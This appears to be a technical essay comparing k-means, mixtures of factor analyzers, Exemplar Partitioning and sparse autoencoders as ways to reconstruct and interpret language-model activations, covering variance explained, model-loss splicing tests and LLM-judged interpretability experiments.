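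If the first component also held 78% of the variance in Heimersheim's data, the 12.6% of total variance that the 16,384 clusters left unexplained would be 57% of the remaining 22%. K-means would then have explained about 43% of the variance outside the dominant direction, compared with 87% of the total, and even less if that direction held more than 78%. An SAE that explained 95% of the total would explain about 77% of the variance outside that direction. The gap would therefore widen from 87% versus 95% to 43% versus 77%, which makes k-means look like a much poorer substitute. These estimates are rough because the 78% comes from different text (Delisle and Tan used Wikipedia articles).

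Heimersheim said in the discussion that he should compare his results with random Gaussian data. He then reported that k-means seemed to explain 70–85% of the variance of random data too, but added that he hadn't checked the code at all and that readers shouldn't trust the result. He noted that if the result were right, the performance of SAEs would be unsurprising as well. He didn't say which kind of random data he had used. The Gaussian bound, below 4%, rules out his figure for evenly spread noise, but the figure is quite believable for a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations. K-means may therefore get most of its score on Pythia-70M even if the activations have no clusters.

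### Engels's checks and the objections

Engels ran his own clustering on Pythia and could explain only 60% of the variance. His score rose to 72% when he used Heimersheim's original formula, which does not subtract the mean. Heimersheim's corrected score for 4,096 clusters at layer 4 is also 72%, but the two are not comparable because the corrected score does subtract the mean. With the mean subtracted in both cases, Engels explained 60% of the variance and Heimersheim 72–87%.

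Engels didn't give the layer in his comment, but it may have been layer 4. Dropping the mean reduced his unexplained share from 40% to 28%, a factor of 1.43. Heimersheim's results shrink by the same factor at layer 4 and by 1.29 at layer 3. If Engels was looking at layer 4, he came out 12 to 15 points below Heimersheim, and the exchange doesn't explain why. He may have used fewer clusters or fewer training activations, or treated the first token in each passage differently.

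He also tried GPT-2, with 3,072 centroids, four for each of the model's 768 dimensions. K-means explained about 87% of the variance and an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%. He assigned each activation to its truly nearest centroid, to favor k-means as much as possible, and told readers to treat the result with caution. In an earlier attempt, a TopK SAE with four active latents had done about as well as k-means.

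These figures probably come from a more demanding test than the similar-looking ones for Pythia. In the middle layer of GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found 97% of the variance along the first principal component, and their SAEs explained 99.6% of the total. An SAE that scored 95% there would explain less variance than the first principal component alone. So Engels presumably used another layer, left out the first token, or defined variance explained differently. Heimersheim credits him with pointing out a third definition, which computes variance explained for each dimension separately and averages the results. This would stop a few huge dimensions from dominating the score.

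In Engels's experiments, k-means left 13% unexplained and the SAE left 5%, so k-means had about 2.6 times the SAE's error. This ratio may be the most useful number in the results because, unlike the percentages, it doesn't depend on the denominator, as long as both methods use the same one.

The match with an SAE using four active latents is harder to interpret. If both dictionaries had 3,072 entries, identifying one cluster would take about 12 bits and identifying four latents about 42, not counting the latents' strengths. With 30 more bits, an optimal SAE should reconstruct activations at least somewhat better. Either training finds poor solutions when so few latents are active, or much of what a centroid captures doesn't decompose well into a few reusable directions. Engels's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

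K-means had far less training data than the SAEs. Heimersheim's largest training set had 1 million activations, or about 61 per cluster with 16,384 clusters, whereas the SAEs in SAEBench were trained on 500 million tokens. One commenter asked whether k-means had an unfair advantage, because it goes through its training data many times while an SAE may use each activation only once. Repeated passes help k-means settle on good centroids for its sample, but they add no information about activations outside that sample, and Heimersheim scored k-means on activations that were not in its training set. K-means would probably score a little higher in a fairer experiment.

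A commenter raised a more serious objection about model size. They suggested that features in small models mostly track individual tokens, which a single cluster may be enough to capture. In a larger model, an activation might belong to several "clusters" at once, and only dictionary learning could capture that. If so, the gap between k-means and SAEs should widen as models grow. Results from Pythia-70M and GPT-2 can't settle this, but a 2026 paper on clustering models has data from two much larger models.

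### How a mixture of factor analyzers works

Shafran and colleagues included k-means only as a weak baseline for their own regional model, the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). MFA treats each activation as the outcome of a random process. First the process picks a region k, with probability π_k. Then it generates the activation as

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

with μ_k, W_k and z as before (the centre, the local directions and the position along them). The new term, ε, is noise that is independent in every dimension. Both z and ε follow Gaussian distributions, so each region is a Gaussian cloud, stretched along its own few directions. Its covariance is

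C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with the noise variances, which all regions share. Training adjusts the centres, directions, noise and probabilities by gradient descent so as to make the observed activations as likely as possible.

To describe a new activation, MFA first works out how probable it is that each region produced it:

r_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x; μ_j, C_j)

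Here N(x; μ, C) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance C. These probabilities are called responsibilities. For each region, MFA also computes the most plausible position along the local directions:

ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

The reconstruction is the sum of μ_k + W_k ẑ_k over all regions, weighted by the responsibilities. One region usually has nearly all the weight.

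A one-dimensional example shows how MFA differs from k-means. Region A has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 3, region B has its centre at 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are equally common. A point at 3 is closer to B's centre, so k-means assigns it to B and reconstructs it as 5. MFA also accounts for the regions' widths. The point is one standard deviation from A's centre and four from B's, which gives A a responsibility of over 99%. If the shared noise has a variance of 0.25, all of B's variance is noise, while most of A's is not, so MFA reconstructs the point as about 2.9. The squared error is under 0.01, compared with 4 for k-means.

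MFA becomes k-means if we remove the local directions, make all regions equally common, and shrink the noise towards zero equally in every dimension. The local directions require more storage and longer codes. With ten directions per region, MFA stores eleven vectors for each region, compared with one for each k-means cluster, and describes each activation with a region index plus ten numbers.

They trained twelve of these models, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions at each of layers 6 and 18 in Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 in Llama-3.1-8B. They started each model's centres at the k-means centroids of 4 million activations, then trained it on 100 million activations from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Starting the centres at randomly chosen activations made training converge slightly sooner but on a worse fit, and starting them from random noise often led to poor solutions.

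### The errors on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B

For the reconstruction test, Shafran and colleagues used 10 million activations from Wikipedia text. They took existing SAEs from Llama Scope and from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a similar collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The Gemma SAEs had about 65,000 latents. The score is the mean squared error per dimension, so lower is better. Scores can't be compared between rows because activations differ in scale between layers and models.

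| Model and layer | SAE | MFA 1K | MFA 8K | MFA 32K | K-means 1K | K-means 8K | K-means 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.530 | 1.265 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 7.629 | 6.622 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.066 |

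Layer 8 of Llama is an oddity that needs separate treatment. In the other three rows the SAE beats k-means at every size. Dividing the k-means error by the SAE error gives the size of the gap, and comparing the 1K and 32K columns, which are five doublings apart, gives the average gain from doubling the number of clusters:

| Model and layer | K-means error ÷ SAE error, 1K | 8K | 32K | Fall in k-means error per doubling of K |
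|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 6.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 3–10% (uncertain because of rounding) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 5.2% |

The variance k-means explains at each of these ratios depends on how much the SAE explains. If the SAE at layer 6 of Gemma explained 80% of the variance, k-means with 32,000 clusters would explain about 63%.

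Each doubling of the number of clusters reduces reconstruction error by a small, steady percentage. Heimersheim's results for Pythia-70M, from 4,096 to 16,384 clusters, work out to reductions of 6.2% per doubling at layer 3 and 5.7% at layer 4, in the same range as those for models 30 to 100 times larger. By the rate-distortion formula, an ideal code for isotropic noise improves at this pace when the noise has roughly 21 to 28 dimensions. That is far fewer than the 512 to 4,096 dimensions of the activations, but still far too many for single centroids to cover well.

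At this rate, k-means would need about five more doublings, or roughly a million clusters, to match the SAE at layer 18 of Gemma. At layer 6 of Gemma and layer 22 of Llama, it would need nine or ten doublings, or between 16 and 33 million clusters. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the data, and 4 million activations wouldn't be nearly enough to fit that many centroids. Still, the difference in dictionary size between the methods hardly matters here, because the Gemma SAEs had twice as many latents as the largest clustering had clusters, and one more doubling would reduce the k-means error by only about 5 or 6%.

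Adding directions within each region reduces error much more than adding clusters does. At equal K, k-means has 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of MFA, as expected, since MFA stores eleven times as many vectors. But an MFA with 1,000 regions stores only 11,000 vectors, and in every row it does as well as or better than k-means with 32,000. So a good part of what k-means misses is smooth variation within a region, which ten directions describe more compactly than dozens of smaller clusters. This counts against the idea that activations form tight clumps around a few thousand points. It doesn't show that the directions must be local, since an SAE also captures smooth variation, using directions shared by all activations.

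Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs have a lower error than MFA in all settings because they can choose a different combination of latents for every input. Their results contradict this at layer 8 of Llama and at layer 18 of Gemma, where the largest MFA has an error of 4.477 and the SAE has 4.595. That MFA stores 352,000 vectors, compared with about 131,000 in the SAE's encoder and decoder together. But it uses only one region and ten coordinates per activation, so at that layer a regional description does at least as well as a sum of global directions.

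The objection about larger models predicted that the gap between k-means and SAEs would widen with model size, but the table does not support this. On GPT-2, with about 3,000 clusters, k-means had 2.6 times the SAE's error. Interpolating between the 1K and 8K columns gives ratios of about 2.3 and 1.5 for the two Gemma layers and 2.1 for layer 22 of Llama, so if anything the gap shrinks. I would not rely on this comparison much, because the SAEs differ in design, dictionary size and L0, and a weak SAE makes k-means look better.

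### The reversed result at layer 8 of Llama

At layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, k-means with 1,000 clusters has less than a third of the SAE's reconstruction error, and with 32,000 clusters it has less than a quarter. If this were a property of the model, it would be the strongest result for k-means in the literature. Rounding can't explain the gap, which is far larger than the last printed digit, and neither can chance, because the standard errors are below 0.0001.

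The difference between the training and test text is also unlikely to be the cause. The Llama Scope SAEs were trained on a general collection of web pages, books and code, and the test used Wikipedia. When He and colleagues tried their SAEs on passages eight times longer than those in training, the error rose by 12%. A shift in the data would have to be far more harmful than that to multiply the error by four or more at layer 8, and it would also have to leave layer 22 largely unaffected.

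Input normalisation is a better candidate. During training, He and colleagues multiplied all activations at a layer by a constant so that their average length was 64, the square root of the number of dimensions. Afterwards they rescaled the weights so that the SAE could take the original activations. These SAEs keep a latent active only if its strength exceeds a fixed threshold. If someone runs an SAE on activations that are too short for its version of the weights, most latents fall below the threshold and the reconstruction loses most of its terms.

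Such a mistake would do more damage in early layers, where activations are shorter. K-means with 1,000 clusters has an error twelve times smaller at layer 8 than at layer 22, which suggests that this applies here. If k-means explains a similar share of the variance at both layers, activations at layer 8 vary over distances about 3.5 times shorter. A mismatch of scale could therefore ruin the SAE's result at layer 8 but not at layer 22. *Gemma Scope* SAEs also have weights rescaled to take raw activations, and they show no comparable failure.

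The first token is the other good candidate. He et al. left the beginning-of-text marker out of training, so their SAEs never learned to reconstruct its activation, which is huge in Llama. In the middle layer, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component explained 97% of the variance, but only 3% once they excluded the first position. By these figures, the first positions contributed about thirty times as much variance as all the others together. An SAE error equal to a twentieth of that variance would exceed the total variance of the other tokens.

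K-means doesn't have this problem if its training data included the marker, since one centroid can represent it. If the missed marker added a similar amount of error at both layers, the effect would be much more visible at layer 8, where all the other errors are small. If it added 0.02, for example, the SAE's error on ordinary tokens would be 0.003 at layer 8 and 0.018 at layer 22, and the SAE would have lower error than k-means at both layers. The size of the effect also depends on the length of the test passages, because the marker is a smaller fraction of the tokens in longer ones.

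A simpler mistake may also have given an SAE activations from the layer next to the one it was trained on, since some software counts the output of the first layer as layer 0 and some as layer 1.

Two quick checks would separate these explanations. The first is to count the active latents. A Llama Scope SAE should use about 50 per token, so a much lower count at layer 8 would suggest that the scale of the input is the cause. The second is to repeat the test without the first position in each passage. If the SAE's error then drops below 0.005, the beginning-of-text marker caused the high error. This check is also worth running on Gemma, because *Gemma Scope* left out the marker in training too. If the marker is inflating those SAE errors, k-means is further behind on Gemma than the table shows, and MFA's narrow win at layer 18 may disappear.

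## Model loss when the reconstruction is put back

Discussing his clustering results, Heimersheim remarked that the whole model's loss matters more than reconstruction error, and that SAEs might do much better than k-means on that measure. A centroid can be close to an activation and still lack information that later layers use. To test for this, an experimenter has to replace the activation with the centroid and measure the model's loss.

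### The splicing test

The test works in the same way for any dictionary:

1. Run the intact model on some text and record its probabilities for the next token at every position.
2. Run it again on the same text, up to the chosen layer.
3. Replace each token's activation with its reconstruction.
4. Let the remaining layers run on the reconstructions, and record the new probabilities.
5. Compare the two sets of probabilities.

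Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction is drastic, because the later layers have no other source of information about the text. Plain k-means gives those layers one of only K vectors for each token, so all the tokens in a cluster become identical to them. Karvonen and colleagues run the test on 3,200 passages of 128 tokens.

Two measures are common. Cross-entropy, the loss in "loss recovered", is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability of the token that actually came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole list of probabilities. With p(t) for the intact model's probability of token t and q(t) for the probability after splicing, it is

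KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), summed over all possible tokens and averaged over positions

Suppose the intact model gives 50% to the correct token, 40% to a second and 10% to a third, and that splicing swaps the last two. The cross-entropy stays at 0.69, but the KL divergence is 0.42, because the predictions have changed. SAEBench turns this into a score in the same way as for the loss. The formula, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) writes it out, is

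KL score = 1 − KL(original, reconstruction) / KL(original, zeros)

Cross-entropy can improve after splicing. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which describes an SAE method that selects among a model's layers, reports a loss 0.197 lower with the reconstruction than with the original activations. The method used the true next token to select the layer, which could leak the answer, but the loss still fell by 0.206 when the selection used the model's own top prediction instead. Loss recovered would exceed 100% here, even though the reconstruction has changed the model's behaviour. KL divergence can't fall below zero, so the change would register as an error.

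### Why equal errors can do unequal damage

Squared error weights all directions equally, but the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. In the attribute example, ten clusters, one for each colour, explain 64% of the variance, and the remaining error comes entirely from language and grammatical role. Replacing activations with these centroids would not increase the model's loss if the next token depended only on colour, but would work no better than using the mean activation if it depended only on language.

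For a small error e, the damage is approximately

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. Squared error would be a perfect guide only if F were the same in every direction.

Gao and colleagues compared SAEs with an L0 of 128 on GPT-2 small and found that TopK SAEs raised the model's loss less than other designs with the same squared error. Within one design, at a fixed L0, the relationship between squared error and added loss was very regular. Because this relationship differs between designs, an SAE's curve can't be used to estimate the added loss for k-means from its squared error.

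In early 2024, interpretability researchers found that replacing GPT-2 small's residual stream with SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as replacing it with random vectors at the same distance from the original. The SAE errors appeared to be pathological, falling in the directions that most affect the model's predictions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed that SAE errors change the model's predictions more than isotropic noise does, but traced much of the gap to the choice of noise. Noise with the uneven spread of real activations affects predictions more than the isotropic noise used in the original comparison. They drew pairs of random vectors from a Gaussian matched to the activations and used the difference between the two as the direction of the noise. At layer 6, this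 noise changed the predictions about as much as most SAE errors did. The match varied considerably from layer to layer, so the new baseline doesn't fully explain the gap.

When they rescaled SAE errors to the same length, the errors of standard SAEs with a lower L0 did more damage to the model's predictions. If that trend continues down to an L0 of 1, as it is for k-means, k-means will increase the model's loss more than we would expect from its squared error. Short errors hardly changed the predictions, but beyond a certain length the damage grew steadily. K-means errors are usually longer than SAE errors, so more of them may be beyond that length.

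A long error can still be harmless, depending on its direction. Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. The errors of these SAEs did little damage up to a length of about 50, compared with an average distance of 82 between two real activations. K-means has no such objective, so its procedure does not favour harmless errors.

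A centroid is also an average, so it may not resemble any activation the model produces. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) suggests that SAE reconstructions mostly do resemble real activations. The experimenters moved an activation step by step towards a target and noted where the model's output changed most abruptly. This happened after about 41 steps on average when the target was a real activation or an SAE reconstruction, and after 52 when it was random. It would be easy to run the same experiment with centroids as targets.

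*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits SAE error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder, which may contain more of the error that the SAE itself introduces. K-means error is simply the difference between an activation and its cluster's average, and splicing in the reconstruction removes all of that difference. Adding random noise of the same length would keep the difference and add an unrelated vector, which later layers may be able to filter out.

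### How EP builds its clusters

The closest thing to a splicing test of k-means uses Exemplar Partitioning (EP), the one-pass clustering method. EP needs a distance threshold before it starts. To set it, Rumbelow centres and rescales a sample of activations, measures the distances between pairs, and takes a chosen percentile of those distances. The splicing test used the tenth percentile, so about one pair in ten was closer together than the threshold.

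EP then goes through a stream of text once. Each activation joins the region of the nearest stored example, or exemplar, if that exemplar is within the threshold. Otherwise the activation becomes a new exemplar. The process stops when a full batch of 16,384 activations produces no new exemplars. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it stopped after 344,064 activations with 203 regions.

The six-point example shows how this differs from k-means. With Euclidean distance, a threshold of 4 and the points taken in the order given, (0,0) becomes the first exemplar, and (0,3) and (3,0) join it. Then (6,6) becomes the second exemplar, and the last two points join it. The clusters are the same as with k-means, but their representatives are (0,0) and (6,6) instead of the means (1,1) and (7,7), and the total squared error is 36 instead of 24. The order of the points also matters. If (0,3) came first, (3,0) would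 start a third region because it is 4.2 away from (0,3).

Rumbelow kept the exemplars fixed because updating them as running means often produced huge regions that drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the stream. EP records the mean of each region but doesn't use it to build the dictionary.

K-means moves its centroids to reduce squared error, so it places more of them where activations are common. EP adds a region wherever an activation is far from every exemplar, even if such activations are rare. K-means should therefore reconstruct better with the same number of clusters, and 203 well-placed centroids would probably score better than EP did.

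### EP's scores on Gemma-2-2B

EP's reconstruction in this test keeps a strength, as a top-1 SAE does, so it is not a pure one-hot code. For an activation a and centre μ, Rumbelow finds the region direction b, of length 1, that has the largest dot product with a − μ. The reconstruction is

â = μ + s·b, with s = (a − μ)·b, or zero if that is negative

Without the strength s, the scores would probably be lower. The direction b can come from either the region's mean or its exemplar:

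| Score at layer 12, 203 regions | Region means | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered (cross-entropy) | 0.524 | 0.455 |
| KL score | 0.540 | 0.469 |
| Variance explained | 0.531 | 0.496 |

Each exemplar is the direction of a real activation, but that didn't help here. The means explained only 3.5 percentage points more variance than the exemplars but recovered 7 points more of the loss. All these figures come from a single build, with the text in one order.

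Rumbelow's variance figure probably uses the standard definition, because it isn't labeled "legacy". SAEBench now gives that label to its earlier formula, which it calls incorrect, according to the list of metrics in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025).

To see how bad a score of 0.524 is, take the earlier invented losses of 3 for the intact model and 12 for the zeroed one. The loss with EP's region means is then

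12 − 0.524 × (12 − 3) ≈ 7.3

and with exemplars it is 7.9. A loss of 3 is equivalent to choosing blindly among 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 7.3 to choosing among nearly 1,500.

Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs at the same layer of the same model, with between 4,000 and 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. The smallest SAE dictionary has about 20 times as many entries as EP's, and the largest has over 300 times as many. Karvonen and colleagues plot loss recovered against L0. For a numerical comparison, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, with an average L0 of 69, explained 77.6% of the variance and recovered 98.3% of the loss, averaged over all layers.

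EP left about twice as much variance unexplained as those SAEs (47% against 22%) but failed to recover 28 times as much of the loss (48% against 1.7%). If unrecovered loss were proportional to squared error, EP would have recovered over 95%. The difference fits Lee and Heimersheim's finding that small errors do almost no damage and larger ones do much more. EP may also discard information that later layers rely on, or the difference may just come from the different models and layers involved. A comparison across models can't separate these explanations.

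### Zeros, the mean or training compute

Gao and colleagues object to zeroing activations as a baseline because it makes poor reconstructions look good. EP's score of 0.524 is far from high, but this baseline may inflate it too. EP's reconstruction includes the centre μ, a large component shared by all activations, which zeroing removes. Restoring μ alone might therefore account for a good part of the score.

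If replacing every activation with the mean gave a loss of 7, the mean alone would score (12 − 7)/(12 − 3), or 56%, which is more than EP's 52.4%. The information about regions and strengths would then have made the predictions worse. This is unlikely, given how much variance EP explains, but the published scores don't rule it out.

*SharedSAE* (2026) avoids this problem by using the mean activation as the baseline. A score of 0 then means that the reconstruction does no better than the mean, as with variance explained. The mean and the zero vector are both constants, so neither gives the later layers any information about the text, but the mean disrupts those layers less. That makes it the better baseline for judging what a clustering adds.

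Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much training compute a normal model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the reconstruction put back. Suppose that, in some family of models, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10%. If the intact model has a loss of 3, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of 3.33. That loss scores 96% on the scale where 12 is 0% and 3 is 100%. A score of 92% would correspond to a hundredth of the compute. This measure makes it easier to distinguish scores near the top of the scale, where most SAEs are.

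This measure is less useful for EP. A loss of 7.3 would correspond to over a hundred million times less compute, far beyond the range where such a trend could hold. The measure also requires a family of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. A large model with a damaged layer may also fail in different places from a small intact one, even if their average losses are equal. The simplest remedy is to publish the losses themselves, which SAEBench already computes for the original activations, the reconstructions and the ablation.

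### The missing test of k-means

Nobody seems to have published a splicing test of plain k-means against SAEs with the same dictionary size. Heimersheim's code wraps the centroids in SAEBench's template for custom SAEs, so he could have run the test with little extra work, but his script records only unexplained variance. Engels also reported only variance explained for his clusterings of Pythia and GPT-2, and Shafran and colleagues reported their k-means results as squared errors.

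Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B would suit the experiment because SAEs with about 16,000 latents already exist there. The experimenter would fit 16,384 centroids to about 50 million activations, or about 3,000 per cluster, and splice in the reconstructions twice, once using a pure one-hot code and once with free strengths. The gap between the two results would show how much of EP's score might come from its strengths. The comparison should include new SAEs with an L0 of 1, 2 and 4, since the SAEBench suite starts at 20. All the dictionaries should be tested on the same unseen text, with the mean activation as one of the baselines.

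The experiment should also separate the size of an error from its direction. If k-means has a squared error E_k and the SAE has E_s, the experimenter can move each activation x only part of the way to its centroid c:

x + α(c − x), with α = √(E_s/E_k)

Both methods then have the same average squared error. At layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, where the largest clustering had 1.9 times the SAE's error, α would be about 0.73. If the shortened k-means errors still raise the loss more than the SAE's errors do, the centroids discard information that matters more to the later layers. If both raise the loss equally, the original gap in loss between the methods comes mostly from the size of their errors.

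An experiment that needs less compute could use the EP dictionary Rumbelow has already released for layer 12. It has 20,295 regions, slightly more than the 16,000 latents in the SAEs, but Rumbelow has published splicing scores only for the dictionary with 203 regions. Karvonen and colleagues needed about nine minutes on one consumer graphics card to run this part of SAEBench on an SAE of similar size. If EP's error falls with dictionary size as fast as k-means error did on Gemma-2-2B, the larger dictionary should explain about 66–70% of the variance, up from 53%. The loss could improve by much more or much less, depending on whether the extra regions separate activations that lead to different predictions.

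## Interpretability judged by people and by language models

Heimersheim also read the top examples for some of his Pythia-70M clusters and found related words and contexts, much as one does for SAE latents. He said this was only a quick skim.

A check like this can hardly fail. The top examples of a cluster are the activations nearest to one centroid, so they are also close together, and a network that predicts the next word tends to give similar activations to words with similar continuations. Jeffrey Elman saw this in 1990, when he clustered the activations of a small recurrent network and found that nouns and verbs fell into separate groups, although he had given the network no labels for either. Heimersheim also knew which examples were in the same cluster as he read them, and he didn't report how many clusters made no sense. A stronger test hides the cluster assignments from the judge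 and counts the judge's mistakes.

### Real examples against decoys

The 2026 forum post on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct runs such a test with a language model as the judge. Its author took 50,000 documents from the Pile, cut each to 512 tokens, and recorded the residual stream at layer 20 for every token except the first. The nearly 25 million activations were centred and scaled to length 1. The author ran ordinary k-means on a sample of 1 million to get 64 clusters, then repeatedly split every cluster in two, using k-means with K = 2 on its members, until there were 2,048. The author then assigned each activation to the nearest of the 2,048 centroids, so each of the 64 coarsest clusters is a union of 32 small ones.

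The author interpreted some of the 64 coarse clusters as adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun cluster split sensibly, first into physical things and social or abstract things, then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. The verb cluster did not split sensibly, and its first split separated forms of "to be".

For the test, the author kept the 20 examples closest to each centroid, after removing duplicates. An example is a marked token with up to 25 tokens of text on either side. Each trial used 21 clusters picked at random. The real set held all 20 examples from one cluster, and the decoy set held one example from each of the other 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash saw both sets in random order and had to pick the real one, so guessing would be right half the time. The author ran 500 trials at each of the six levels from 64 to 2,048 clusters. Another 500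 trials used an SAE with 65,536 latents from the same layer, with each latent's examples ranked by activation strength.

Gemini picked the real set about 97% of the time for clusters and 79% of the time for SAE latents. The coarsest clustering did nearly as well as the finest. With 500 trials, the standard error of the SAE figure is about 2 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. These scores also understate the gap because they include lucky guesses. Assuming Gemini guessed at random whenever it didn't recognise the real set, it recognised 94% of the cluster sets and 58% of the latent sets.

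### How deep the twenty examples go

The author suspects that the latents scored lower because their top 20 included weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. The clusters shared a pool of 10.32 million examples and the latents a pool of 2.55 million:

| Dictionary | Average candidates per entry | Share of candidates in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 clusters | 161,000 | 0.01% |
| 2,048 clusters | 5,000 | 0.4% |
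| SAE with 65,536 latents | 39 | 51% |

The clustering results give little evidence of how much this difference in depth matters. From 64 clusters to 2,048, the share of candidates in the top 20 grows 32-fold, and accuracy doesn't fall. But the smaller clusters are also tighter, which could hide a loss of accuracy from going deeper. Even at 2,048 clusters, the top 20 are only 0.4% of the candidates, far below half. The same pool would have to be split into about 265,000 clusters to give them 39 candidates each.

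The SAE average is also rough. The author dropped latents with fewer than 20 examples, so the remaining latents must have averaged more than 39, and the top 20 were less than half of that average. But a latent that barely met the cutoff was tested on almost its whole range.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* gives some idea of how much weak examples lower judges' accuracy. Its two authors judged 56 latents from SAEs trained on a small model, SmolLM2-135M. Each question showed them four passages that activated a latent, all from the same tenth of its range of strengths, and one intruder that didn't, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time with the strongest examples. With the same correction for guessing, these figures become 56% and 73%, a difference of about 16 points, compared with the 36-point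 gap between clusters and latents on Qwen. Differences in example strength could therefore explain much of that gap, and perhaps all of it, since the top 0.01% is a far more selective group than the top tenth.

The coarse clusters have another advantage, unrelated to the SAE, because they are judged by the 20 examples nearest their centres. The centre of a cluster of 161,000 assorted nouns may lie among the uses of a single word, in which case those 20 examples would look coherent however mixed the rest of the cluster was. Even without clustering, the 20 nearest neighbours of any activation in a crowded part of the space would probably have something obvious in common. The post does not include this comparison as a control, so its 97% may reflect the similarity of neighbouring activations more than the boundaries that k-means draws between them.

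### A matched test

The sampling rule from the intruder test would fix most of this. An experimenter could rank the members of a cluster by distance from the centroid, divide them into tenths, and take all the real examples in a trial from one tenth. For a latent, the examples would be ranked by activation strength instead. The results would show how quickly each kind of unit stops being interpretable away from its best examples.

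Both methods should also have the same dictionary size and the same number of candidates per entry. Giving each of the 65,536 latents 5,000 candidates would take nearly 130 times as many examples as the post used for them. Shrinking the clusters' pool would be much easier, because the author could draw a random sample of 80,000 examples from the existing data, which would leave each of the 2,048 clusters with about 39. If accuracy stayed at 97%, that would cast doubt on the author's explanation.

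The decoys could also be harder. They mix examples from 20 random clusters, so the judge only has to notice which set has a common theme. Drawing decoys from neighbouring clusters would test whether a reader can tell those clusters apart. This would probably lower the scores a lot, judging by the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) that Shafran and colleagues trained. They asked GPT-5-mini to compare each of 670 MFA regions with its three nearest neighbours. It found that at least one neighbour had the same theme for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%.

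An intruder test can also show what a one-hot code loses. In one variation, all five passages activated the latent, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. When four passages were weak and the intruder was strong, it did worse than chance. The two results would be more similar if the latents simply measured the degree of something, but activation strength evidently carries some meaning. A cluster label doesn't record strength, and it discards any similar information in the distance to the centroid.

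The better language models can stand in for people on this task. Across the 56 latents, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, close to the 0.87 between the two people on a smaller set. Claude mostly rated latents less interpretable than the people did. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time. The forum post doesn't compare Gemini's choices with human ones, but Gemini's 97% leaves little doubt that the sets of cluster examples were easy to tell apart.

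### Two patched prompts

Examples that make sense to a reader may not reflect anything the model uses, so the author also tried putting centroids into Qwen. This method replaces the activation of the last token in a prompt with a vector that has the centroid's direction and the original activation's distance from the overall mean. The model then continues the text as usual.

One cluster contained the token "org" in lines of Java code that import a package. Given a prompt ending in "import java", the model normally continued with a package from the java family, but when the author patched in the cluster's centroid, it continued with one from the org family. Another cluster contained full stops at the ends of sentences. When the author patched its centroid into a prompt that broke off after "was", the model began a new sentence with a capital letter.

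In both cases, the model continued as if the last token had been a typical member of the cluster. So the later layers can at least sometimes use a centroid, even though it is an average. But two chosen examples can't show how often this works. The natural control is to patch in the activation of a single real "org" from another document. If that has the same effect, the experiment shows that the last token's activation largely determines what comes next, which would be true whether or not clusters were the right way to divide activations.

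### The interpretability fraction

Shafran and colleagues asked how much of a single activation's description a reader can make sense of. Suppose a method rebuilds an activation as a sum of parts v₁, v₂ and so on, and that a judge labels each part as interpretable or not. Then

interpretability fraction = (sum of ‖vᵢ‖ over the interpretable parts) / (sum of ‖vᵢ‖ over all parts)

An SAE splits an activation into one part for each active latent, which is the latent's decoder direction times its strength. MFA splits it into only two parts, the centre of the region and the displacement from that centre. If the centre has length 8, the displacement has length 2, and only the centre is interpretable, the interpretable fraction is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8.

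They applied this to 50 activations from the Pile for each method, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The average score was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for the SAEs. They didn't score plain k-means.

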